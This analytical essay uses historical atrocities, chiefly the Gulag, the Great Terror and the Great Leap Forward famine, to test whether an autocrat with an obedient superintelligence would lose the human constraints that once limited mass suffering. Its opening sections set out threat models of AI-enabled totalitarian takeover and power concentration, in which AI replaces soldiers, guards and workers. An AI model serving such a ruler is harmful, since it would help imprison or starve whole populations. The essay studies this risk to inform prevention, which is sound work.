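# What past state atrocities show about the suffering an autocracy with obedient superintelligence could cause

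## The question, the cases and the terms

Several governments of the past hundred years have imprisoned, starved or killed enormous numbers of their own people. The largest examples are the Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin and China under Mao Zedong. North Korea and the Chinese region of Xinjiang still hold great numbers of people in detention. Historians have long asked why such atrocities begin. Research on artificial intelligence has raised newer questions about what limited the suffering, what stopped it, and whether any of these would work against a ruler with a machine that carried out every order.

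The argument for worry starts from the limits on past atrocities. Most were outside the ruler's control, and most came from other people. Stalin could not guard a camp, drive a prison train and type up the arrest lists alone, and Mao could not collect even one province's grain by himself. They needed officials, soldiers and workers, who could stall, lie about the figures, refuse or change sides. If an obedient machine could do all that work, those limits would disappear, and a cruel ruler would face few limits other than physical ones.

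*Liberty by Design*, an essay on automation and tyranny, argues that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even if ordered to, and that a fully automated army would remove this limit on a commander's power. But in 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police found enough men to shoot hundreds of thousands of people in about sixteen months. It is therefore worth checking how much people's unwillingness to kill has limited past rulers before assuming that automation would remove an important limit.

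### Terms

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. This definition comes from a talk by Max Daniel, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published as *S-risks* (2017). The Center later reworded it to compare the suffering with what one should expect in the future. None of the cases below meets Daniel's definition. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, gives a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship as one outcome worse than extinction. It adds that researchers in the field often have something worse in mind, such as a dictatorship of this kind that can settle space, or one whose victims include digital minds (software that can feel).

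Daniel thought evil intent was a tiny part of what people should worry about, and that accident and conflict were likelier routes to suffering on that scale. This is a real objection to putting dictators at the centre of the subject, but it is weakened by the fact that dictators also cause suffering by accident, as Mao did in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward.

An obedient superintelligence is an AI that is more capable than people at nearly every task and does whatever its controller wants. If a ruler told it to find every household in a province that had hidden grain, it would search using satellite pictures, phone records and its own drones. It would not need human inspectors, who might take a bribe or feel sorry for a family.

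No known system fits that description as of December 2026. AI agents already do much skilled computer work, but far from everything people do, and their developers cannot guarantee that they will follow instructions. In *Extreme power concentration*, another 80,000 Hours guide, Hadshar (2025) reports that many people expect the leading AI projects to be running millions of superintelligent systems within a decade.

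Intent alignment means that an AI tries to do what its controller wants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano explained the term this way on the podcast AXRP (2021), without requiring that the controller's aims be good. The grain-finding machine is intent aligned. Much safety research aims at this property to avoid misaligned AI, which pursues aims that no person or group meant it to have. Success would remove that danger but not the danger of a controller with bad aims. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that this second danger may be greater, since current models are more patient and honest than most people and future ones may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. This argument depends on future models resembling today's, and Forethought concedes that heavier training for economic output could make them less nice.

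A constraint is anything that prevented, limited or ended an atrocity. Examples include soldiers' refusal to shoot and a camp's need for prisoners who are fit to work. Some constraints don't depend on anyone's choices, such as the fact that a state cannot seize more grain than was grown.

Autocracy is government that concentrates power in one person or a small group. Totalitarianism is autocracy that also demands complete submission from the whole population, usually in the name of an official ideology.

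### The cases

The Soviet camps grew under Stalin from about 1930 into a vast system known as the Gulag, after the Russian acronym for its head office. Prisoners, who included ordinary criminals and people guilty of nothing, cut timber, mined gold and coal, and dug canals, often in the far north. From 1934 the interior ministry, called the NKVD until 1946 and the MVD afterwards, ran the camps. During the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938 it also ran the secret police. The deadliest part of the Terror was the mass operations, in which the NKVD arrested and shot people by category. The largest operation targeted former rich peasants, criminals and other supposed enemies, and Moscow gave each region a quota for it. The operations against ethnic Poles and other national minorities had no quotas set in advance. Shootings on that scale stopped in late 1938, but most of the camps were still running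 when Stalin died in March 1953.

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. Officials merged farms into huge communes, sent peasants to smelt iron and build reservoirs, and exaggerated the harvests they reported. The state then based its grain procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain from villages, on those reports. The famine that followed was worst from 1959 to 1961 and killed tens of millions of people, and Mao was still in power when it ended.

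The Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and is usually said to have ended with Mao's death in 1976. Mao urged students and workers to attack teachers, party officials and people with "bad" class backgrounds, partly to break his rivals inside the Communist Party. Much of the killing happened in country towns and villages, as new local authorities and the army took charge, though most people outside China remember the Red Guards, the students who answered Mao's call.

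North Korea and Xinjiang are the two cases that have not ended. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and its government sends people it considers disloyal to political prison camps, often with their relatives and sometimes for life. In Xinjiang, in the far west of China, Xi Jinping's government began in 2017 to intern Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples on a mass scale, in what it called vocational training centres. Courts gave many others long prison terms. The police used cameras, checkpoints and a database that flagged people for investigation, which makes Xinjiang the only one of the cases in which the state used computers to help pick its victims.

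### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back to the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan started from the one good thing he saw in totalitarian regimes, that the main ones were short-lived. Hitler's lasted twelve years. Soviet killing fell steeply after Stalin died, and within a few years of Mao's death Deng Xiaoping was letting the Chinese live fairly normal lives. Caplan asked whether this was inherent in the system or luck.

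Caplan thought these regimes ended mostly by luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao died in office, and their rule was secure even while millions starved under it. Change came with their successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but released most of the forced labourers, and a later successor, Mikhail Gorbachev, began reforms that ended in the collapse of the whole system. Caplan thought new leaders softened mainly because there were freer countries next door. Party elites could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can isolate itself, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. A tyrant would avoid both problems if there were no free countries left in the world.

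The chapter barely mentions AI. Caplan worried about technologies that might keep doubters from reaching the top: brain scans, drugs for docility, genetic screening, and life extension for the leader. He thought better surveillance of ordinary people mattered less, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had already been enough to keep a country afraid. A footnote discusses Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible because he thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

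80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), by Stephen Clare, moved AI from the footnote to the centre. Clare names three forces that have brought totalitarian regimes down and gives AI an answer to each:

- Against foreign rivals, a state with much better AI might gain a decisive military lead.
- Against resistance at home, AI could speed up work on surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons.
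- Against the problem of succession, a dictator could leave an AI in charge, with many copies and error-correcting software to keep its goals from drifting.

Caplan and Clare both estimated the risk. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not shrink, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained. Clare estimated about 0.3% for roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: 25% that technology makes permanent rule possible, 25% that someone tries for it, and 5% that the attempt succeeds. The two estimates cover different periods and slightly different events, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much Caplan and Clare disagree. The estimates are useful because they show that Caplan thinks safety depends on the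 number of countries, while Clare thinks it depends largely on the resistance a would-be permanent dictator would meet.

David Althaus, who has written on the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, doubts that this resistance is so dependable. In a reply to Clare, he points out that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and that they now produce perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the world's output. A totalitarian or fanatical regime might keep a share of the future without ever ruling the world, and Althaus tentatively puts the chance that one does so and causes astronomical suffering at perhaps more than 1%.

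Hadshar explains the part about replacing people most clearly. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and whoever runs a project of that size has to persuade the staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A workforce of AI systems doesn't need persuading. If machines also do the farming, manufacturing and fighting, a population that objects has no labour to withhold and no force to threaten with, so strikes and uprisings stop working.

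Hadshar also gives the best reason for doubting the gloomy conclusion. Autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a ruler who could not lose it would have no rational motive to torture dissidents, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. Caplan, however, argues that the brutal regimes of the twentieth century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used it mainly to remake human beings into willing servants of the state. If he is right, security would have done little to make Stalin or Mao less brutal. But Caplan also allowed that a government that could make its people docile with drugs or genetic engineering would have less need to terrorise them. The amount of suffering therefore depends heavily on what rulers want once their power is secure.

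The historical cases can help fill a gap in this literature. Caplan and Clare write mainly about how long a regime lasts, which can differ from how long its atrocities last. The Great Terror ended fourteen years before Stalin's death, and China's famine ended nearly fifteen years before the end of Mao's rule. In both cases, something other than the ruler's fall limited the harm, and we can't identify it by studying only what brings regimes down.

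### Three questions for each constraint

For each supposed constraint, we need to ask whether it really limited the harm, because a machine that removed it would change little if it never did much. A constraint may have been present when the killing stopped without having caused it to stop. The Gulag's need for labour may sometimes have given camp bosses a reason to keep prisoners alive, but a boss who could ask the police for new prisoners had much less reason to feed the ones already there.

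Another question is whether a constraint worked through people. A decision to take less of a harvest did, while the size of the harvest did not. Many constraints are a mix of the two. Stalin died of natural causes, but Khrushchev and other party leaders chose to make the releases that followed, and different men might have chosen differently.

Whether a machine could replace a guard, a clerk or an informer depends on whether it is capable and obedient enough, and on whether the ruler trusts it. Foreign armies are different because a ruler has to defeat or deter them and cannot replace them with something more loyal. If a machine mines gold better than a starving prisoner, the ruler has one less reason to keep prisoners alive, but also one less reason to arrest people in the first place.

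## Population data: how many died and how many were imprisoned

To tell what limited an atrocity, we need to know roughly how large it was and when it rose and fell. For the Chinese famine and the Soviet camps, we know this mostly from population statistics. Historians who use these statistics still disagree by millions of deaths, mostly because they differ on a few assumptions.

### How demographers count famine deaths

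Chinese officials kept no reliable count of the people who starved. Demographers therefore estimate excess deaths, which are the deaths during the famine minus the number expected from mortality in normal years.

If few people enter or leave a country, the number of deaths between two censuses equals the population at the first, plus the births in between, minus the population at the second. *Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982* (Hill, 1988), written for the World Bank, makes this calculation. China had 582.6 million people in mid-1953 and 696.4 million in mid-1964, with an estimated 270.7 million births in between. That leaves 156.9 million deaths in eleven years, but local registers had recorded only 94.6 million.

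Hill took the births mainly from a 1982 survey that asked women about all the children they had borne. Zhao and Reimondos (2012), in *The Demography of China's 1958-61 Famine*, rate it among the best demographic surveys ever conducted and think it was unaffected by the cover-ups that distorted other sources. The survey could not cover families in which every woman had died.

The next step is to work out when people died. Hill estimated that the registers recorded about 80% of deaths at age ten and over, so he used them to date those deaths. They recorded only about 30% of deaths among younger children, so for this group he compared each year's births with the number of survivors in the later censuses.

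Hill's table shows 70.2 million deaths between mid-1958 and mid-1962. How many of these the famine caused depends on which year is used as the baseline for normal deaths. Using the year before, when 12.2 million people died, gives a famine toll of about 21 million. Using the year after, when 10.1 million died, gives about 30 million, which matches Hill's own total.

To estimate deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine, Peng (1987), in *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces*, uses the average death rate of 1956 and 1957 as a baseline, because deaths tend to fall below normal just after a famine has killed the weakest people. China's death rate had been falling throughout the 1950s and would probably have kept falling, so Peng accepts that this baseline may make the toll look too low. On Peng's figures, recorded death rates exceeded the baseline by a total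 of about 22 per thousand over the five years from 1958 to 1962, or some 14 million deaths. Peng also reports that only about 64% of deaths were recorded. If normal deaths and famine deaths were missed equally often, the corrected toll is about 22 million.

### Why the famine estimates run from 16.5 to 45 million

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of the famine's death toll from three researchers: 16.5 million from the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million from the demographer Judith Banister and 45 million from the historian Frank Dikötter.

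Coale published the lowest of these estimates in 1981, before China released its 1982 census and survey. It is close to the roughly 15 million deaths that the uncorrected official death rates give when compared with 1957. Using better data, Coale (1984) adjusted the recorded death rates for underreporting in *Rapid Population Change in China, 1952-1982*, which Zhao and Reimondos list among the studies that found around 30 million deaths. Coale therefore had reason to abandon the 1981 figure. Even the uncorrected rates rule out the two or three million deaths that some neo-Maoist scholars have proposed, according to the Dublin Review of Books.

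Banister's estimate of 30 million deaths is based on the newer data and corrects for deaths missing from the registers. *Famine in China, 1958-61* (1984) gives almost the same total.

Dikötter started from 32.5 million, an estimate that the historian Cao Shuji had built from local histories. He raised it to at least 45 million because reports in the Communist Party's archives gave more deaths than the local histories did. In *Great Leap into Famine*, a review of Dikötter's book, Ó Gráda (2011) objects most strongly to Dikötter's baseline death rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda thinks the rate was about 25 per thousand just after the 1949 revolution and could hardly have dropped to 10 in less than a decade.

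Dikötter's baseline death rate of 10 per thousand is close to the official 10.8 for 1957, which came from registers that missed many deaths. Hill estimates 19 per thousand for the year before the famine. In a population of 650 million, the difference between 10 and 19 per thousand is almost 6 million deaths a year. Using a fuller source for deaths during the famine but the registers for normal deaths therefore counts millions of ordinary deaths as famine deaths.

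The London Review of Books' review of *Tombstone* notes that 45 million is 10 million above most experts' estimates, but calls it "not preposterous". Ó Gráda says specialist demographers' estimates range from 18 to 32.5 million. The census arithmetic fits that range much better than it fits 45 million.

Some larger death tolls mistakenly include people who were never born. The Cato Institute's *There's a mystery in China that's decades old* finds that China had about 52 million fewer people in 1962 than its earlier population growth implied. Many of these missing people were never conceived, because hungry women are less fertile and couples put off marrying. The article estimates 36 million deaths after subtracting them.

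### The Soviet camps and the release of the dying

Soviet camp officials kept far more detailed records, but they had good reason to make the numbers look better than they were. The records show 1.6 to 1.7 million deaths between 1930 and 1955, among roughly 18 million prisoners. This count leaves out many prisoners who died shortly after the camps released them.

Medical release began in 1930 and continued, with interruptions, until after Stalin's death. During the war, camp doctors certified that prisoners had incurable conditions, and courts approved their release. *Soviet Repression Statistics* (Ellman, 2002) points out that the official list of conditions included two bureaucratic terms for starvation. In April 1943 the head of the Gulag forbade camps to include the deaths of released prisoners in their mortality figures.

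Releasing prisoners before they died left camp bosses with fewer people to feed and guard, raised output per prisoner, and lowered the camps' death rate. The historian Golfo Alexopoulos, writing for the Hoover Institution, quotes a health official from the Molotov region who had to explain her camps' high mortality in 1945. The official told her boss that the rate would have been lower if they had released people a bit earlier.

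*Factory of invalids* (Nakonechnyi 2020), an Oxford thesis, traces what happened to invalids after the camps released them. In 1943 the rules allowed release for starvation only once it had become irreversible. Many of the sick then had to travel thousands of miles, often without warm clothes, on at most 1,200 to 1,400 calories a day if they got any food at all. Civilian hospitals and homes for invalids took in at most 3.5% of them. Between autumn 1942 and May 1944, the courts released about 341,000 invalids, while the camps recorded about 284,000 deaths.

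Nakonechnyi found records of 758,443 medical releases from 1941 to 1955. The central records for the 1930s are mostly lost, but fragments survive, including a plan to release 64,000 invalids in the summer of 1933. From these he estimates 1 to 1.1 million releases in all. Nobody tracked how many of these people died soon afterwards. Nakonechnyi assumes that 85% of those released in the worst years did, which adds 800,000 to 850,000 deaths and brings the total to about 2.5 million. The 85% is an informed guess, but the total doesn't depend heavily on it. If only 30% of all released invalids died, the total would be about 2 million, and if all of them died, it would be about 2.7 million.

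In a 2017 book, Alexopoulos estimated at least six million Gulag deaths. She argued that the camps released hundreds of thousands of dying prisoners a year in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Nakonechnyi agrees that medical release hid deaths, but shows that she misread the heading "directed to other places of detention" in the camp statistics. She took it to include the release of dying prisoners, but it meant transfers between camps and colonies. For the last three months of 1952, she counts over 90,000 medical and related releases, while the Justice Ministry recorded 1,164. The ministry's figure is incomplete because some sick prisoners also got out through parole and amnesties, but these routes are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Without the transfers, her estimate has little support. Former prisoners' memoirs also mostly describe conditions improving after 1947.

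The true figure could still be well above 2.5 million. Until late 1934 the Soviet republics ran a separate prison system, which held almost 800,000 people in May 1933. Historians have no total for deaths in it. The estimate also leaves out people the state exiled to remote settlements.

The release of dying prisoners also shows how a constraint can have little practical effect. Senior officials worried about high mortality and often investigated it. A camp boss could satisfy them by feeding prisoners better, but also by sending the dying away. An obedient AI that reported every death truthfully would end this deception, but it would save lives only if the ruler wanted the prisoners to live.

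### The cases side by side

| Case | Dates | Deaths | People imprisoned | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet camps and colonies | 1930–1953 | 1.6–2.5 million; at least 6 million according to Alexopoulos | About 18 million over the whole period | Camp records, with corrections by Nakonechnyi |
| Great Terror | 1937–1938 | 0.95–1.2 million, including 682,000 recorded shootings | About 1.5 million arrests | Secret police records, in Ellman |
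| Great Leap Forward famine | 1958–1962 | 16.5–45 million | No reliable total | Censuses, registers and local histories; range from Meng and colleagues |
| Cultural Revolution | 1966–1976 | Hundreds of thousands to about 2 million | No reliable total | Chinese county histories |
| North Korea's political camps | 1950s to now | Probably hundreds of thousands | Roughly 80,000–120,000 at a time | Former prisoners' testimony and satellite images |
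| Xinjiang | 2017 to now | No reliable total | Perhaps 1 million or more interned; several hundred thousand sentenced | Leaked police files, official statistics and satellite images |

The first two rows overlap because Ellman's range for the Terror includes prisoners who died in the camps during those two years. The figures for North Korea and Xinjiang are much less reliable than the rest because neither government lets outsiders inspect its records or camps.

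Two more famines occurred under the same regimes. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 6.5 million deaths in the Soviet famine of the early 1930s. They also give a common figure of 2 to 3 million for North Korea's famine in the 1990s, but warn that there are few reliable studies. The Soviet famine may therefore have killed more people than the camps and the Terror combined. This means that control over food matters at least as much as the number of guards and executioners when assessing what a more capable ruler could do.

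### What death counts miss

A death count leaves out everyone who suffered and lived. Most prisoners survived the Gulag, and most Chinese peasants survived the famine, including parents who had watched their children starve. A count of person-years of imprisonment includes some of this suffering, where one person-year is one person held for one year.

We can estimate the total time prisoners spent in the Gulag. Nakonechnyi gives the number of recorded deaths and the death rate for each year after the war, and dividing the first by the second gives the average number of prisoners. In 1950, for example, 24,674 deaths at a rate of 0.95% imply about 2.6 million prisoners, and so 2.6 million person-years. The same calculation for every year from 1945 to 1953 gives a total of about 19 million person-years. For 1930 to 1944, we can add up the police's January headcounts, which historians published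 after the archives opened. These rise from about 180,000 in 1930 to 1.9 million in 1941, then fall during the war, and total 16 to 17 million. Prisoners therefore spent about 35 million person-years in the Gulag, an average of roughly two years for each of the 18 million.

Deaths and imprisonment can move in opposite directions. Between 1945 and 1950, recorded deaths in the camps fell by 70%, while the number of prisoners rose by about 85%. The camps were holding more people than ever, so looking only at deaths would give the false impression that the system was shrinking.

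Xinjiang is a case of long confinement with few confirmed deaths, so a ranking by deaths would put it at or near the bottom of the table. But if, to use round numbers, half a million people there serve an average of ten years each, they would lose 5 million person-years even if they all survived. That would be a seventh of the Gulag's total, and each prisoner would lose five times as many years as the average Gulag prisoner did.

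Person-years have a weakness too, since they treat all years as equally bad. A year in a logging camp in 1942, when huge numbers of prisoners were starving to death, was far worse than a year in most camps in 1952. Person-years of imprisonment also leave out people who went hungry at home. To measure suffering properly, we would need to know how bad each year was as well as how many people lived through it, and no census or camp register records how bad a year was. But person-years help show a danger that death counts miss. A ruler whose machines could feed, treat and guard prisoners indefinitely might imprison millions of people for life while reporting hardly any deaths.

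## Regional statistics: what caused the Great Leap Forward famine and what ended it

The Great Leap Forward famine was far worse in some places than in others. In 1960, its deadliest year, officials recorded 68.6 deaths per thousand people in Anhui and 54 in Sichuan, but only 12.3 in Shaanxi. In a review of *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of Communist Party documents edited by Zhou Xun, Bernstein (2013) says research on the famine still has to explain these differences. They are also a good clue to the famine's causes, because nearly all of China was poor, so poverty alone can't explain why people in Anhui died at more than five times the rate of people in Shaanxi.

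### Enough food, but not in every village

Meng and colleagues first checked whether the countryside had enough food. The 1959 harvest had to last through the worst months of the famine, and the state took 24% of it in the 19 provinces they studied. The rest came to 2,329 calories a day for each person in the countryside. They estimated that people needed an average of 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. Rural areas therefore kept almost three times the food needed to prevent mass death. The state would have had to take 73% of the harvest to bring the average down to the survival level.

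These figures probably make the food supply look better than it was. Ó Gráda warns that the harvest statistics may still contain some of the exaggeration of the time, and may count grain with its husks on. The calculation also treats seed and animal feed as food. And 804 calories looks low for survival, since it allows a grown man only 900. But even if husks made up a quarter of the weight, the average would still have been about 1,750 calories. An equal share of that would have left peasants hungry and weak but should not have killed tens of millions of them, so some villages must have had far less than others.

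The villages with the least to eat were often in the places that grew the most food. In normal years, Meng and colleagues found no link between a province's grain output per person and its death rate. In the famine years, a province that grew 10% more grain per person had roughly 1% more deaths. False harvest reports could have produced this pattern, so the researchers instead estimated each harvest from the weather, soil, land area and population. They also compared 511 counties and found that those with better growing conditions had fewer people born around the time of the famine still alive in 1990.

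Ó Gráda, by contrast, finds that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions and in those where harvests fell most. Both findings could be right, because a province can grow a lot of grain and still be poor.

### How a fixed quota starved the better farmers

Meng and colleagues blame the famine on how the state set grain procurement. Planners tried to leave each place about enough to live on and take the rest, so they took a larger share from places that grew more. They fixed the amount in advance and did not reduce it when the harvest was bad.

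Suppose that two villages of the same size are each meant to keep 220 kg of grain per person, and that both harvests turn out 15% smaller than expected:

| Kilograms per person | Richer village | Poorer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Fixed quota | 180 | 30 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 212.5 |
| Left to eat | 160 | 182.5 |

The richer village grows much more grain but has less to eat. Its harvest falls by 60 kg per person, compared with 37.5 kg in the poorer village, and the whole loss comes out of the villagers' food.

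There is enough grain for both villages to have almost exactly what was planned, but the state would have to cut the richer village's quota to 120 kg per person and send the poorer one 7.5 kg per person. The state would then get 112.5 kg for every two villagers instead of 210 kg. Someone in Beijing would have to accept that cities, exports and reserves would get little more than half the grain planned for them.

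Quotas were rigid partly because information travelled slowly. Beijing often needed more than a year to find out what a place had harvested, so planners worked from figures that were at least two years old. Local leaders also often understated their harvests to keep more grain. Fixed quotas gave them less reason to do this, because the quotas didn't depend on what they reported.

To estimate how many deaths this system caused, Meng and colleagues calculated the harvest planners would have expected from each province and compared it with the actual harvest. Death rates rose with the shortfall, and their model predicts roughly normal mortality where there was no shortfall. By this estimate, rigid procurement explains 32–43% of the famine's deaths. The lowest figure comes from a version of the model that adjusts for how zealously each province carried out the Great Leap Forward. Meng and colleagues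 call the calculation crude, and it can't separate deaths caused by taking too much grain from deaths caused by sending relief too late.

### Why the harvest fell

China's grain output fell by 15% in 1959 and another 16% in 1960. The government blamed the weather, but *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) attributes only about 16% of the fall to it. The paper attributes 52% to excessive grain procurement, which left peasants hungry over the winter and too weak to farm properly the next year. Another 29% came from moving workers and land out of farming, and 17.5% from the communal mess halls, which wasted food. Greater use of modern inputs made up for some of these losses. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (Bramall, 2011) uses county data and also finds that weather played only a minor part, but it rejects the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao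 and the party leadership.

The harvest limited how much Mao could take, and taking too much one year reduced the next year's harvest. He therefore had a selfish reason to keep peasants fit for work, but he still took too much in 1959.

### What Beijing knew

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in the working paper *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, doubt that procurement was always so rigid. When the Yangtze flooded in 1954, Beijing cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million tons the previous year to 1.5 million. It also sent Hubei 450,000 tons of grain, although the province normally supplied others. Beijing helped flooded provinces again in 1956. Fan and colleagues think it failed to do the same in 1959 because local officials had deceived it.

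All 22 provinces in the table exaggerated the 1958 harvest. Shandong reported 50 million tons, about four times the real figure. Sichuan reported double its real harvest, and even Jilin, which exaggerated the least, added 13%. Officials in Guangdong claimed a rice yield equal to about 450 tonnes per hectare, though ten would be excellent today.

The leaders in Beijing knew that officials were exaggerating, but not by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, assured Mao that even after discounting for false reports, the harvest was at least 375 million tons, when it was actually about 200 million. Mao worried about what to do with the supposed surplus and proposed planting less grain, and the area sown fell by about a tenth in 1959. China's net grain exports that year were 4.16 million tons, enough to give 19 million people 220 kg each.

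Exaggerated harvest promises made fixed quotas much deadlier. If the leaders of the richer village had promised 500 kg per person instead of 400 kg, the state would have set the quota at 280 kg. After the bad harvest, the villagers would have had 60 kg each, or about 590 calories a day.

Officials had good reason to lie, because Mao promoted enthusiasts and removed sceptics. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure the effect of ambition. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. They found that the alternates took more grain and that rank alone could explain about 17% of the excess death rate.

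This figure is no longer safe to use. The *American Political Science Review*'s editors warned in a 2023 notice that errors may make the core findings of *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared officials close to the dividing line between the two ranks and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average gap. Officials' ambition plausibly made the famine worse, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

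Fan and colleagues also used decisions about grain to compare what Beijing and the provinces knew. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send away. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining procured grain to sell back to their own villages. If either group knew about the famine and wanted to relieve it, its decisions should have favoured the places that were starving.

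In 1959 and 1960, the governments of provinces with worse famine sold more grain back to their villages, so they seem to have known about the famine by 1959. But Beijing did not begin to take less grain from these provinces until 1961, and in 1959 it tended to take more from the provinces that were suffering most.

Fan and colleagues assume that Mao would have sent help if he had known about the famine. The grain statistics would look the same if he had known and done nothing, so they don't prove that Beijing didn't know until 1961.

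There is strong evidence that Mao knew a good deal about the hunger. In April 1958 the party's central office circulated a summary of acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. Bernstein notes that in October 1958 Mao expressed concern about 40,000 people who had starved in Yunnan, and in spring 1959 about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), adds that in late 1958 Mao condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food. Mao also recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause.

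Dikötter goes further in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, arguing that Mao received many reports of the horror and still demanded more grain. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, also concludes from the archives that the failure of the Great Leap Forward was soon evident and that the leadership deliberately ignored it. Ó Gráda thinks the leaders learned the full scale of the disaster only late, but holds Mao responsible for creating a system that kept this information from them.

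These accounts are easier to reconcile if we consider what Mao knew at different times. By spring 1959 he knew his policies were starving people. The following winter he probably did not know how many millions were dying, and his own actions at Lushan were the main reason.

### Lushan and the winter of 1959

When the party's leaders met at Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Great Leap Forward and the false harvest reports. According to Fan and colleagues, the letter didn't mention famine. But Meng and colleagues write that Peng was the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. They think the state could have procured less grain that autumn if the other leaders had listened to him.

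Mao treated the letter as an attack and purged Peng. He then revived the radical policies he himself had criticised a few months earlier and launched a harsh campaign that branded 3.65 million party officials as "rightists". The party later found that 70% of them had been branded wrongly. The campaign gave officials a strong reason not to report bad harvests.

That season the state seized almost 40% of the national grain crop and kept 28% of the crop after selling some back to the countryside. Officials who had reported false harvests had to deliver grain that did not exist. In Shizhu county in Sichuan, officials tortured their subordinates to make them uncover hidden stores, and the subordinates went home and tortured villagers. In one commune, a party secretary announced that anyone who refused to take part in the beatings was a rightist. In different parts of that commune, between 20%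 and 50% of the people died.

Some people tried to tell Beijing about the famine. The documents that Bernstein reviews include six cases in which local officials intercepted letters to Mao or to party committees. A county secretary in Guizhou had the police hold back a hundred letters, including one from an official who had written to Mao about mass starvation and ended up doing hard labour for it. In Shizhu, some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints. Party investigators later judged that letters from ordinary people there had been fairly accurate.

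Fan and colleagues estimate about 4 million excess deaths in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. These figures are based on official death rates, so they are at the low end of the range of estimates, but they give a fair idea of the timing. Most of the famine deaths came after Peng wrote his letter.

### How the famine ended

Mao expressed concern about deaths again in spring 1960 but did not press officials hard enough to stop the deaths. That summer the government began sending some workers back to their villages. The turning point came in October, when Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where 1.05 million people, about one in seven residents, had died of hunger and violence. The report shocked him. He blamed local officials and class enemies, but he also ordered investigations across the country and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages.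 The next spring Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, went back to his home village in Hunan and became a fierce critic of the Great Leap Forward.

In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. It cut procurement and raised grain imports from 66,000 tons to 5.8 million. It closed the mess halls, so families could store and cook their own food again, and let them grow sweet potatoes for themselves. It also moved millions of workers back to farming and sometimes ignored black-market trade in food.

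Deaths fell by about four-fifths in a year, even though the 1960 harvest left the countryside with less food per person than the 1959 harvest had. Deaths fell partly because the weakest people had already died, but the speed of the fall suggests that the government could have saved many lives earlier by changing who got the food. In 1960 its granaries held 16.5 million tons of grain, enough to give 75 million people 220 kg each.

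Historians disagree about whether Mao chose this retreat. Fan and colleagues give the older view that other leaders pushed Mao aside. In January 1962, some 7,000 officials met in Beijing to discuss what had gone wrong. Liu attributed 30% of the disaster to nature and 70% to human error. Mao faced unprecedented criticism, and Liu largely took over. On this view, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution four years later partly to get his power back.

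The other view is that Mao consented to the retreat. He had no remedy of his own, accepted that the crisis needed drastic measures, and chose to leave the daily work to others. The timing favours this view. Mao ordered the investigations in 1960, and told the Central Committee in January 1961 that building socialism should take half a century. The relief and imports came a year before the 1962 conference, so his humiliation there can't have caused them. In September 1962 he stopped the retreat by calling for renewed class struggle, which he could hardly have done if he had lost control of the party.

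Mao was still under pressure from critics of the Great Leap Forward, and he had reason to worry about unrest. Between September 1960 and January 1961, groups of people robbed trains about 30,000 times. But the famine could end without anyone removing Mao, though he had to decide, on his own or because others convinced him, that it was worth ending.

### Would a free press have prevented it?

The economist Amartya Sen argues that no major famine has happened in a democracy with a reasonably free press. His best-known example is India. About 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and India has had nothing comparable since independence. Sen thinks a free press helps by warning the government that people are hungry and by making it harder for politicians to ignore them.

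China in 1959 shows how much a government can lose without early warning of a famine. Newspapers reported record harvests. The state had closed the private grain markets, so a sudden rise in prices could not reveal a shortage. The head of the national statistics bureau told provincial offices to give local leaders whatever figures would please them, but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked. A newspaper free to print the real figures, or villagers' letters, would have made the famine impossible to hide.

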